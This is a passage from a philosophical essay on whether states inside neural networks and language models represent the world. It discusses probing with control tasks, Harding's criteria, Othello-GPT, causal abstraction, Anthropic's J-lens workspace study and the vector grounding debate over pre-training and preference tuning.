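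The results don't conflict, though some of the wording does. The model hasn't forgotten anything, if forgetting means making information unrecoverable. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the final activations "faithfully encode the full input", which is true if it means that the activations identify the input, but it doesn't show that the model uses most of it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) separates the directions in which activations for different prompts differ from the directions in which a small change would most affect the prediction. These need not be the same, so the activations can preserve a difference between two prompts that has little effect on what the model does.

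Saxe and colleagues' objection to binning also applies to the newer study, because the model itself never sorts its activations by direction. The correlation with test scores is some evidence that the coarse pattern matters, but a correlation across models from different developers could have many causes.

This counts against the idea that a representation is simply a reduced copy. If a state had to lose information about its input to represent anything, the last list of activations in a language model couldn't represent anything, because it loses almost no information about the prompt. Dretske's argument still holds if the loss occurs in one part of the list, or in how later steps respond to it, as with the three switches. Keeping all the information doesn't make a state a representation either, since the theorem applies equally to an untrained transformer with random weights, which produces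 gibberish.

### Wu's presupposition problem

Neither discarding nor retaining information is enough to make a state a representation, so something else must be involved. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that no existing theory can explain how a state that carries information first comes to represent. Wu distinguishes representation in a more demanding sense from carrying information, as smoke does about fire, and from encoding statistical regularities, as any trained network does. In the demanding sense, a representation stands for something, the system uses it in a way that is sensitive to what it stands for, and it can be wrong by the system's own standards. High mutual information does not guarantee that a state meets any of these conditions.

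Wu examines five approaches and claims that each starts with a system that already represents. The criticism fits the *language of thought* hypothesis well. On this view, thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the brain. Fodor, who defended it, argued that people can't acquire a basic concept by forming and testing hypotheses, because they would already need the concept to state the hypothesis. The theory can therefore explain how a thinker combines symbols, but not how anything first came to have a symbol.

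Wu's argument against teleosemantics accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation. But according to teleosemantics, a selected state has content only if some mechanism uses it in the right way, which Wu takes to mean using it as a representation. The theory would then need to explain how that organized use began. If it appeals to an earlier selected mechanism, the same question arises about that mechanism, and so on. Wu concludes that a successful theory must describe the system before it began to represent, without assuming that it already did, and must make the change intelligible and not arbitrary.

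One reply is that every explanation stops somewhere. Wu answers with an analogy from biology. Geneticists could use genes to explain heredity before anyone knew what genes were made of, but nobody could appeal to genetic copying to explain how the first self-copying molecule arose. Wu also thinks that combining several theories doesn't help if each of them makes the same assumption.

The comparison is good, but teleosemantics seems able to escape it. The first beavers to dive at the sound of a tail hitting the water may simply have been startled, without using the splash as a sign of anything. If startled beavers survived more often because a splash usually came with danger, selection would preserve the reaction for that reason, and the splash would gradually acquire its content. A mechanism responds to the splash at every stage, but at first the response is only cause and effect. Wu can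 still fairly ask why a long enough history of this kind should make the splash *about* danger, but that question concerns whether teleosemantics is true, not whether it assumes what it sets out to explain.

The same test applies to a standard of relevance. An engineer who chooses wetness as *Y* in the information bottleneck must already be able to think about wetness. If every standard of relevance came from someone's choice, the first representation could never have arisen. But Wu's first condition rules out only the assumption that the system being explained already represents, so an engineer's thoughts don't disqualify an explanation of how a network came to represent anything. A standard also need not come from anyone's thoughts. A plant needs water whether or not anything represents water, and drought kills some plants and spares others.

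A standard of relevance based on what a system is trying to find out would fail the first condition, because trying to find something out already involves representing it. A standard based on needs, or on whichever weights reduce an error, meets that condition. The second condition is harder to meet. The sieve has a standard of relevance and discards what doesn't fit it, but it still represents nothing. The sieve lacks a further process that uses the result in place of the thing it came from, and a theory has to add such a process to make the change intelligible.

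## How information merely present in a network is told from information it uses

Researchers can check whether any part of a neural network uses a given state, because they can read every activation, change it and run the network again. Neuroscientists rarely have that much control over a brain. In the driving network, this method is enough to tell which unit the network uses and which it doesn't. But a language model has billions of weights, and nobody knows in advance which activations to read or what to change them to.

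Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four properties that people have in mind when they call an internal state a representation. A state carries *information* about something if the two are statistically dependent. The information is *useful* if it is relevant to the system's goals, and it is in a *usable format* if another part of the system could easily read it. The system *actually uses* the state if the state causally affects what happens later.

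A state can have some of these properties without the others. The signals leaving an animal's retina contain information about which object is in view, which matters for much of what the animal does, but a simple mechanism couldn't extract it without a lot of further processing. A rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a format that is very easy to use, although texture doesn't help the rat find its way through. The driving network's idle unit carries useful information in a usable format, but the network doesn't use it.

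Baker and colleagues do not say which properties a representation must have. An engineer building a device to read signals from a paralysed person's brain needs a signal the device can use, whether or not the brain uses it. But someone trying to explain a system's behaviour, including its errors, needs to know what information the system actually uses. When people first put on glasses that flip left and right, they reach to the wrong side of things. Their visual system still carries as much information about where things are as before, so the amount of information cannot explain the mistake.

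### What a probe finds

A *linear probe* tests for information in a usable format. To find out whether a layer of the driving network carries information about wetness, an engineer records the layer's activations *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for thousands of pictures that someone has labelled "wet" or "dry". The probe computes

*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

and answers "wet" if *s* is above zero. A training program adjusts the probe's own weights and the number *b* to reduce its errors, leaving the driving network as it was, and the engineer then tests the probe on new pictures. Suppose a layer has two units and the probe settles on 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ − 0.5. Activations of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.9, so the probe answers "wet", while 0.2 and 0.6 give −0.7, so it answers "dry". The probe's weights define a *direction* in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far each picture's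 activations lie along it.

A more powerful probe is a small neural network with a layer between its input and its answer. Such a probe may do the computation that the researcher wants to credit to the language model. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that almost every prompt gives a language model a different list of activations. A powerful enough probe with enough training examples could therefore learn to read nearly any property of the text from those activations, including properties that the model never computes.

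Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect when a probe succeeds by memorising a label for each word. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a *control task* by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. "Cat" might get the label for past-tense verbs, for example, and would keep it in every sentence. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

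| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the smaller one on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the control task, so its slightly better score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a hidden layer did better with random rules (93.0 per cent) than with real grammar (92.3 per cent).

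One difficulty with selectivity is that it depends on the activations as well as the probe. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with both the part-of-speech task and the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads properties out by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, while the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task, which is false if the activations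 identify the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids control tasks by measuring how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe gets a worse score if it needs a complicated rule or many examples.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they now design them around the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes still beat their controls, so their success did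 not depend on position alone.

Even a probe with perfect controls shows only that information is present in a form that is easy to extract. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which a property such as the verb's tense never varied and so could not help. Probes could still recover the tense well above chance. Much of this information came from the word encodings the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. Ravichander and colleagues also scattered properties through the examples as random noise, and found that networks encoded those too.

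Even an untrained network may contain patterns that people can interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by adding together a few *features* from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this method to transformers with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as high on an automated test of interpretability as those from trained models. The activations of a random transformer still carry information about which words are in the text, so a feature that responds to one word needn't reflect anything learned. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites this work as a reason for caution about such features.

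They think there is stronger evidence for some features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and reaches its highest activations only for that bridge. When researchers artificially raised its activation, the model answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but it shows less about what the feature does at ordinary levels of activation.

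### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas that many philosophers share into tests that researchers can run. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The researcher chooses a task and a way of scoring the output. The activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information to perform the task, and if they could misrepresent the property. She offers these three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition.

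A successful probe is enough for the *information* condition. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, then

*I*(*Z*;*h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − *L*,

where *L* is the probe's average error in bits on new examples, measured by how improbable it rated the right answers. Suppose half the sentences in a collection have a singular subject and half a plural one, so that *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe with an average error of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number.

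To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher changes an activation so that it carries less of that information, leaves its other information intact, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding calls this an *ablate* intervention. For instance, a model that continues "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention removes information about number, the two should move towards 50 per cent each. If the model instead switches to 99 per cent "was", the intervention has probably disturbed information about tense.

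The test is difficult because nobody knows how the downstream layers read the activation. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the intervention to make every plausible probe less certain, but researchers can train only a sample of these probes. One method trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it relies on, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. The repetition is needed because the network may hold the same information in another direction. For the same reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction cannot show whether a network needs the information. Deleting many directions may damage other information too, and Harding points out that a non-linear probe can sometimes recover the property even then.

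Her example of *misrepresentation* is an imagined case in which BERT, a language model, judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. BERT may have taken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, a researcher would use a *correct* intervention, changing an activation until the probes classify the word as a noun and leaving everything else alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the activation had misrepresented the word. An activation with no information about parts of speech could not misrepresent them in this way.

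Two later accounts drop the last condition, that a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* argues that misrepresentation alone explains nothing, so criteria for recognising representations don't need to include it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant because its criteria for belief already include accuracy and use. Harding's case for keeping the condition is stronger. People often study a model's internal states to explain a failure, and without the possibility of error her conditions would also admit the firing pin and other causal mediators.

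In the driving network, the idle unit and the working unit both pass the information test, but only the working unit passes the test of use. The accidental copy also passes both tests, because Harding lets the researcher choose the task and asks nothing about how the network came to perform it. She does this deliberately, so that people with different theories of content can use the same tests. A teleosemanticist would have to add a requirement about training.

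### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used a model that had learned to continue games of Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the experiment to explain probing. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, and a disc may have changed colour many times since it was placed.

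Kenneth Li and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2022, trained a small transformer on 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3". The model learned to predict the next square and was never given a picture of the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000 moves, compared with 93 per cent of the time for an untrained copy. To check that the model had not memorised games, they trained another one on data that excluded every game with a particular opening move. It still made almost no illegal predictions in games that began with that move.

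They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised model. So the probes could not have worked out the board by themselves from a random network's activations.

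To test whether the model used the board information that the probe found, the researchers edited that information. They picked a square, such as one with a black disc, and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe read it as white, leaving the list of moves unchanged. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves that it predicted and legal ones that it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the unedited model's predictions differed from the edited board's legal moves by 2.68 squares on average. After the edit, the difference fell to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no real game could produce, which the model could not have seen in training.

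This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because the edit changed the predictions in the way a change to the board should, as Harding's "expected way" requires.

The linear probes had done poorly because of the labels they were trained on. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg trained linear probes to tell the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), and these were almost perfectly accurate. Adding or subtracting the corresponding direction edited the model's internal board state. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so labels relative to the current player let it apply the same computation every time. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher's labels don't match the distinctions the network uses. The content of the state the model uses also seems to be whose disc is on a square, not whether the disc is black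 or white.

Later work casts doubt on how unified this internal board is. A 2024 analysis found that the model seems to work out each square from many local rules, for example that the disc on a certain square flips if the last move was on one neighbouring square and a particular pattern of discs lies beyond it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello models treat two lists of moves that lead to the same board as equivalent. A model trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games often did not. These results are consistent with the model using its encoding of the board, but they show that someone who can read an accurate board from a model's activations, and change its moves by editing them, may still not have found anything like a general procedure for the game.

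### Matching a network to an algorithm

The Othello experiment changed one kind of state and observed one kind of output. A more ambitious aim is to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, with each step in the right causal place. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define what this would take. There must be a map *τ* that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map *ω* that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every allowed intervention *i* on the network *N*, the result must be the same whichever way one gets there:

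*τ*(run *N* after *i*) = run the algorithm after *ω*(*i*).

If these agree, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. The definition covers both what does happen and what would happen under interventions nobody has made.

They illustrate this with an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if the two checks give the same answer. A small network can do this without a unit for either check. One unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, with negative results replaced by zero. The first two inputs match exactly when these two activations are equal.

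Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 0. Both pairs match, so the output should be 1. A researcher then runs the network on 1, 0, 0, 0, copies the activations of the first two units, and pastes them into the original run. Researchers call this swap an *interchange intervention*. The pasted activations are unequal, so the algorithm predicts that the first check will fail and the output will change to 0. If the network's output changes as predicted, here and in all the other cases, the match between the network and the algorithm holds.

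The result depends on which maps are allowed. In another of their examples, a system has a variable for the first check and a variable for the final answer, but none for whether the second pair matches. The second check can be worked out from the first check and the answer, so a suitable map will appear to find a variable for it. A map with enough freedom can do most of the computing itself. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as needed. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, which holds for almost all transformers. The map can then identify the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that lead to the required output.

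They also showed this in practice on a task where a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the map was flexible enough, language models with random weights matched the algorithm for this task in 100 per cent of interchange interventions, even though such models cannot do the task. This is the same triviality problem as with the three coins, which could be made to match the distances between any three towns, but here the match includes causes and effects.

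An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, for the same reason that Hewitt and Liang preferred simple probes. But this restriction would hide anything the network encodes in a non-linear way. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction tells us little without an assumption about how networks encode information. Geiger and colleagues accept that looser maps would allow too many claims about representation, and argue that these claims should be judged by generalization and prediction. A good match should predict what happens for inputs and interventions that were not used to find it. This is a reasonable test, and researchers can strengthen it by trying the same family of maps on a random network. If the maps succeed there too, the match can be explained by the maps themselves rather than by anything the trained network learned.

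### The words a model is ready to say

The most detailed recent attempt to separate the information a network uses from information merely present in it comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for states that a model could put into words. They took the idea of a *global workspace* from neuroscience. According to that theory, separate specialised systems do most of the brain's processing, and people can report something and reason about it only once it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many systems can read.

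Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or *J-lens*, measures how a small change to the activations *h* at some layer would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. Averaging this effect over a thousand texts gives a table of numbers, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens computes

*W* *J* *h*,

where *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Each word has its own direction in the space of activations, and the *J-space* consists of the activations that one can build by adding together a small number of these directions.

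For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the answers themselves took effect in later layers, which suggests that the model worked out the animal before the number, and that the animal swap did not work only because "ant" already contains a trace of "6".

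They also compared the J-space with everything outside it. They identified each intermediate concept by a separate method, averaging activations over prompts that implied it, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. A probe would have found the concept in both parts, but over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space components fixed, so that the remainder could not act through them, swapping the remainder worked only 6 per cent of the time.

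Another experiment separates presence from use within the J-space. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" showed up in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the same state was present each time but affected only some of them. The experiment used only eight passages, though the swap worked for nearly every question about the language.

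What enters the J-space also depends on the task. When the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. The J-space typically held about 25 active word directions at a time and never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, the model could still classify a text's sentiment, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell close to zero.

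This is good evidence of filtering for use, because the model makes a small part of its information available for reporting and reasoning, and the question it has to answer affects which part. Unlike the filtering Bergson described, this doesn't require any information to be lost. The information about line width remains elsewhere in the network and still controls where the lines break. By Harding's conditions that information is also in use, so the edge of the J-space marks the limit of what a model can readily report, not the boundary between representations and information that is merely present.

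Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the link between the J-space and speech follows from their method, because they built the lens from effects on words. The results on reasoning are therefore more informative. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Swaps involving number words often failed, which could mean that the model calculates with numbers outside the J-space or that the lens has the wrong directions for them. Independent checks are at an early stage. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download. Anthropic also invited outside commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. They mention that the research changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues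 take no position on whether the models have experiences.

### Why misrepresentation is the hardest condition to test

Most of these experiments create errors instead of explaining errors a model makes on its own. Replacing "spider" with "ant" shows that the later layers use the state as information about which animal is in question, and that a wrong state would lead to a wrong answer. To show that a state has misrepresented something, a researcher has to start from a real mistake, know what the state should have been, and fix the output by correcting only that state. Othello would suit this well, because the rules determine the right board after any list of moves. A researcher could take the model's rare illegal predictions, check whether the internal board was wrong each time, and see whether correcting it removed the mistake.

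Even a successful repair can be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues point out that a system can misuse an accurate state, as may happen with the flipping glasses. If a faulty connection made the car brake whenever the working unit's activation was low, an engineer could stop the unnecessary braking on dry roads by raising the activation, even though the unit had correctly represented the road as dry. A probe would reveal this only if it read the activation as the later layers were supposed to, and the engineer cannot measure how they were supposed to read it.

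Harding decides what counts as correct by choosing a task. This is easy to accept for the parts of speech in a sentence or the discs on an Othello board, where everyone agrees on the right answer and the model's input determines it. It is harder to accept for a state that seems to be about spiders. If the model's task is to predict text, "ant" is a mistake because it leads to an unlikely next word, whereas if the task is to say how many legs an animal has, "ant" is a mistake about the animal. Replacing "spider" with "ant" produces the same wrong answer in both cases, so the experiment cannot show which mistake the model has made.

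## Whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text

Replacing a model's internal state for "spider" with its state for "ant" changes its answer about legs, so the later layers must use that state. But the state could be about the animal or about the words people tend to write when they mention it. These are hard to tell apart because most of what people write about spiders is true.

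Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a case in which a language model's task determines whether its answer is correct. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model. When someone asks for the capital, the model still answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people would write, because most people would also write "Warsaw".

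### Which kind of grounding matters

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the problem in 2020 by imagining a superintelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the messages that two stranded English speakers send each other, then cuts the cable and answers them itself. It seems wrong to say that its replies are about coconuts, even if they contain the word "coconut".

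In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about a network's activations, which are vectors, or lists of numbers. They argue that some states of language models are about the world whether or not anyone interprets them, but they don't claim that the models understand anything or have minds.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding". A model's state for the word "dog" might be linked to images of dogs (*sensorimotor* grounding), to its states for words such as "pet" and "furry" (*relational*), or to facts about dogs in a database (*epistemic*). Two speakers can also adjust their use of the word until they mean the same thing by it (*communicative*). These four kinds connect one representation with another, so they don't explain how any representation came to be about dogs. Only *referential*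 grounding connects a state with the dogs themselves, so Coelho Mollo and Millière reject Harnad's own solution of connecting symbols with sensory representations. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. A model could learn those inferences from text.

They take the conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about the thing it refers to, through some chain of causes, and selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

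Language models can meet the condition about information indirectly. People write that coconuts grow on palms because coconuts do grow there, and if coconuts grew underground, the texts would be different. Similarly, most people know of enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts about uranium are still about uranium. Texts can carry information about what coconuts are like in general even though, as Williams points out, the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby, since people often mention things that are absent, past or imaginary. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) rejects the overall argument but accepts that an indirect causal link is no obstacle.

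### Whether predicting text is enough

The condition about selection is harder to meet. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and a prediction succeeds if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can give a model's states a further function that depends on the world.

They argue tentatively that predicting text may be enough for this in some areas, because people can express the same fact in many ways. Suppose there are 200 countries and 50 common ways of mentioning a country's capital. A model could memorise 10,000 separate phrases, or it could learn 200 capitals and 50 patterns. The second option leaves more of the network free for other things, so training should favour it.

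They connect this with data compression. A program that uses a model's predictions to encode a text needs −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model gave probability *p*, so it needs 3 bits if *p* is 1/8 and 1 bit if *p* is 1/2. Better predictions therefore give a shorter code, and the shortest code for texts about some subject should use the structure of that subject. They also appeal to the theory that networks learn by compressing their inputs. This is weak support, since Saxe and colleagues found that compression doesn't reliably happen or help, but the argument about phrases and capitals doesn't depend on it.

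A further step is needed, because the 200 items could be the actual capitals or what writers believe the capitals to be. If writers make different mistakes, the items are more likely to be the actual capitals, because a model that has to predict many such writers may do best by storing the truth and adjusting it for each one. Williams describes a possible model that starts from correct geography and modifies it when the text seems to come from someone who knows little. But if nearly all writers share a mistake, storing the truth doesn't help to predict what they write.

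Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is the Othello model, whose internal board affects its predictions. This shows that a model can learn to track something its training text never mentions. It doesn't show that the model would track the truth where texts are wrong, because a list of legal moves fixes the position of every disc and so can't be wrong about the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that games are a special case and that the argument probably applies only in limited areas.

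They also suggest that a model might acquire functions temporarily from examples in its prompt. In a 2022 experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few colour words paired with numerical colour coordinates and asked them for the coordinates of other words. The right answer depends on the colour. However, a model's weights don't change while it reads a prompt, so there is selection only if the model runs something like a learning procedure within its activations. There is some evidence that transformers trained on simple sequences do this, but it is less clear how far large language models do.

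### What human ratings select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on *preference tuning*, in which developers train a model on people's rankings of its answers. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the one they find more accurate. A common method called direct preference optimization then adjusts the model's weights to increase

log₂ [*p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*)] − log₂ [*p*(*l*) / *p*₀(*l*)].

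Here *w* is the answer the judge preferred and *l* is the one it rejected. The model gives an answer probability *p*₀ before tuning and *p* after. If tuning doubles the probability of *w* and halves that of *l*, the quantity rises from 0 to 2. The full method also limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states that help produce accurate answers survive tuning because they carry information about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function. A model that sometimes invents facts can still have such states, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

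Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning could determine whether a model has content, since pre-training produces most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, because quite simple animals have states that are about things. This is a good reply, and fine-tuning has also become less marginal since Grindrod wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it as increasingly central to what models can do in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog.

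Their view still has a consequence that many people will find hard to accept. By an extraordinary coincidence, a model that has had only pre-training could have exactly the same weights as one that has also had preference tuning. The two would give the same answers through the same internal processes, but any state that owed its content to tuning in one model would lack that content in the other. Unlike the accidental copy of the driving network, which had no training at all, the untuned model has a training history that lacks only the preference tuning.

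*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies teleosemantics to the same two stages of training and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent *co-occurrence statistics*, which are facts about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects the states towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in ratings of answers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the data and the ratings, who can easily distort those truths. Ruyant takes the related view that the model as a whole represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers have constructed.

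The two sides' disagreement is visible in the formula for preference tuning, where facts about Poland enter only through the judge's choice of which answer to count as *w*. Suppose the judges rank answers to 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong. States that lead to true answers earn the reward 950 times, while states that lead to whatever the judges believe earn it 1,000 times. In another common method, a separate network learns to predict the judges' ratings and supplies the reward, which adds one more step between the fact and the model.

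Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a careful judge looks things up. If Kraków had always been Poland's capital, the judge would have preferred "Kraków", so the facts explain most of the rewards. Williams agrees, arguing that tuning on ratings selects against false answers *because* they are false. The dispute is therefore over whether training selects states for matching the facts or for matching the judges' beliefs, given that the facts usually explain those beliefs.

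On Millikan's theory, a state represents whatever had to be true whenever the state helped. This seems to support the view that the model's states are about the judges' beliefs. A beaver gains nothing by diving at a false alarm, so there had to be danger whenever the alarm helped. But a model is rewarded as much for a false answer that the judge believes as for a true one, so the judge only had to believe the answer.

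But this argument may prove too much. A pupil who writes that Warsaw is the capital of Poland gets a mark from a teacher who believes it, and would have got the same mark for a false answer that the teacher believed. Nobody concludes that the pupil's belief is about the teacher's opinions. This may be because the pupil has lived in a town and seen maps, and so can relate the new fact to states already connected with the world. A language model trained only on text starts with no such states.

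### Cojocariu on borrowed connections

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that this difference is decisive. A cat stalking a mouse tracks its position and speed precisely without any words. A child has seen, heard and stroked cats before learning the word "cat", which then attaches to the pattern those encounters formed. For Cojocariu, reference is this coordination between one person's experience and a community's use of a word. Text records only the community's use, so a model can connect "dog" with "mammal" as well as any speaker does, but it has no encounters with dogs for the word to attach to.

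He also denies that teleosemantics applies to language models. He says the theory became credible through its application to animals whose survival depended on feeding and fleeing. Developers select language models for producing adequate language, and he thinks the models' connection with the world derives from that of the people who rate their answers.

One of his arguments is weak. He says that every attempt to specify referential grounding produces only another description in language, not the grounding itself. This is true, but a description can be correct without producing the thing it describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière need only describe conditions that some states meet.

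Cojocariu also concludes that no evaluation conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from sufficiently strong mastery of language. This is plausible for tests based on asking a model questions, but less so for interventions on activations, which could show whether a model relies on the actual capitals or on what people usually say about them.

Cojocariu's point about borrowing is stronger, because it weakens the comparison with uranium. People who have only read about uranium have handled metal and felt heat, and they understand uranium partly through these familiar things. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on human intermediaries. But neither of their two conditions for grounding requires direct contact with anything. Borrowing is an objection only if grounding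 also requires encounters of one's own, which Cojocariu describes as subjective and phenomenological. That makes his position closer to the view that grounding also requires experience than to a correction of teleosemantics.

### Maps inside language models

Structural correspondence might seem to avoid these difficulties, since a map can match a town that the mapmaker has never visited. Researchers have found many such matches in language models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took one model's vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man" and added that for "woman". The result was close to the vector for "queen". In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared several models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional space in which similar colours lie close together. The match was modest but statistically significant, although the models had learned only from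 text. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes that could predict the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of models including Llama-2.

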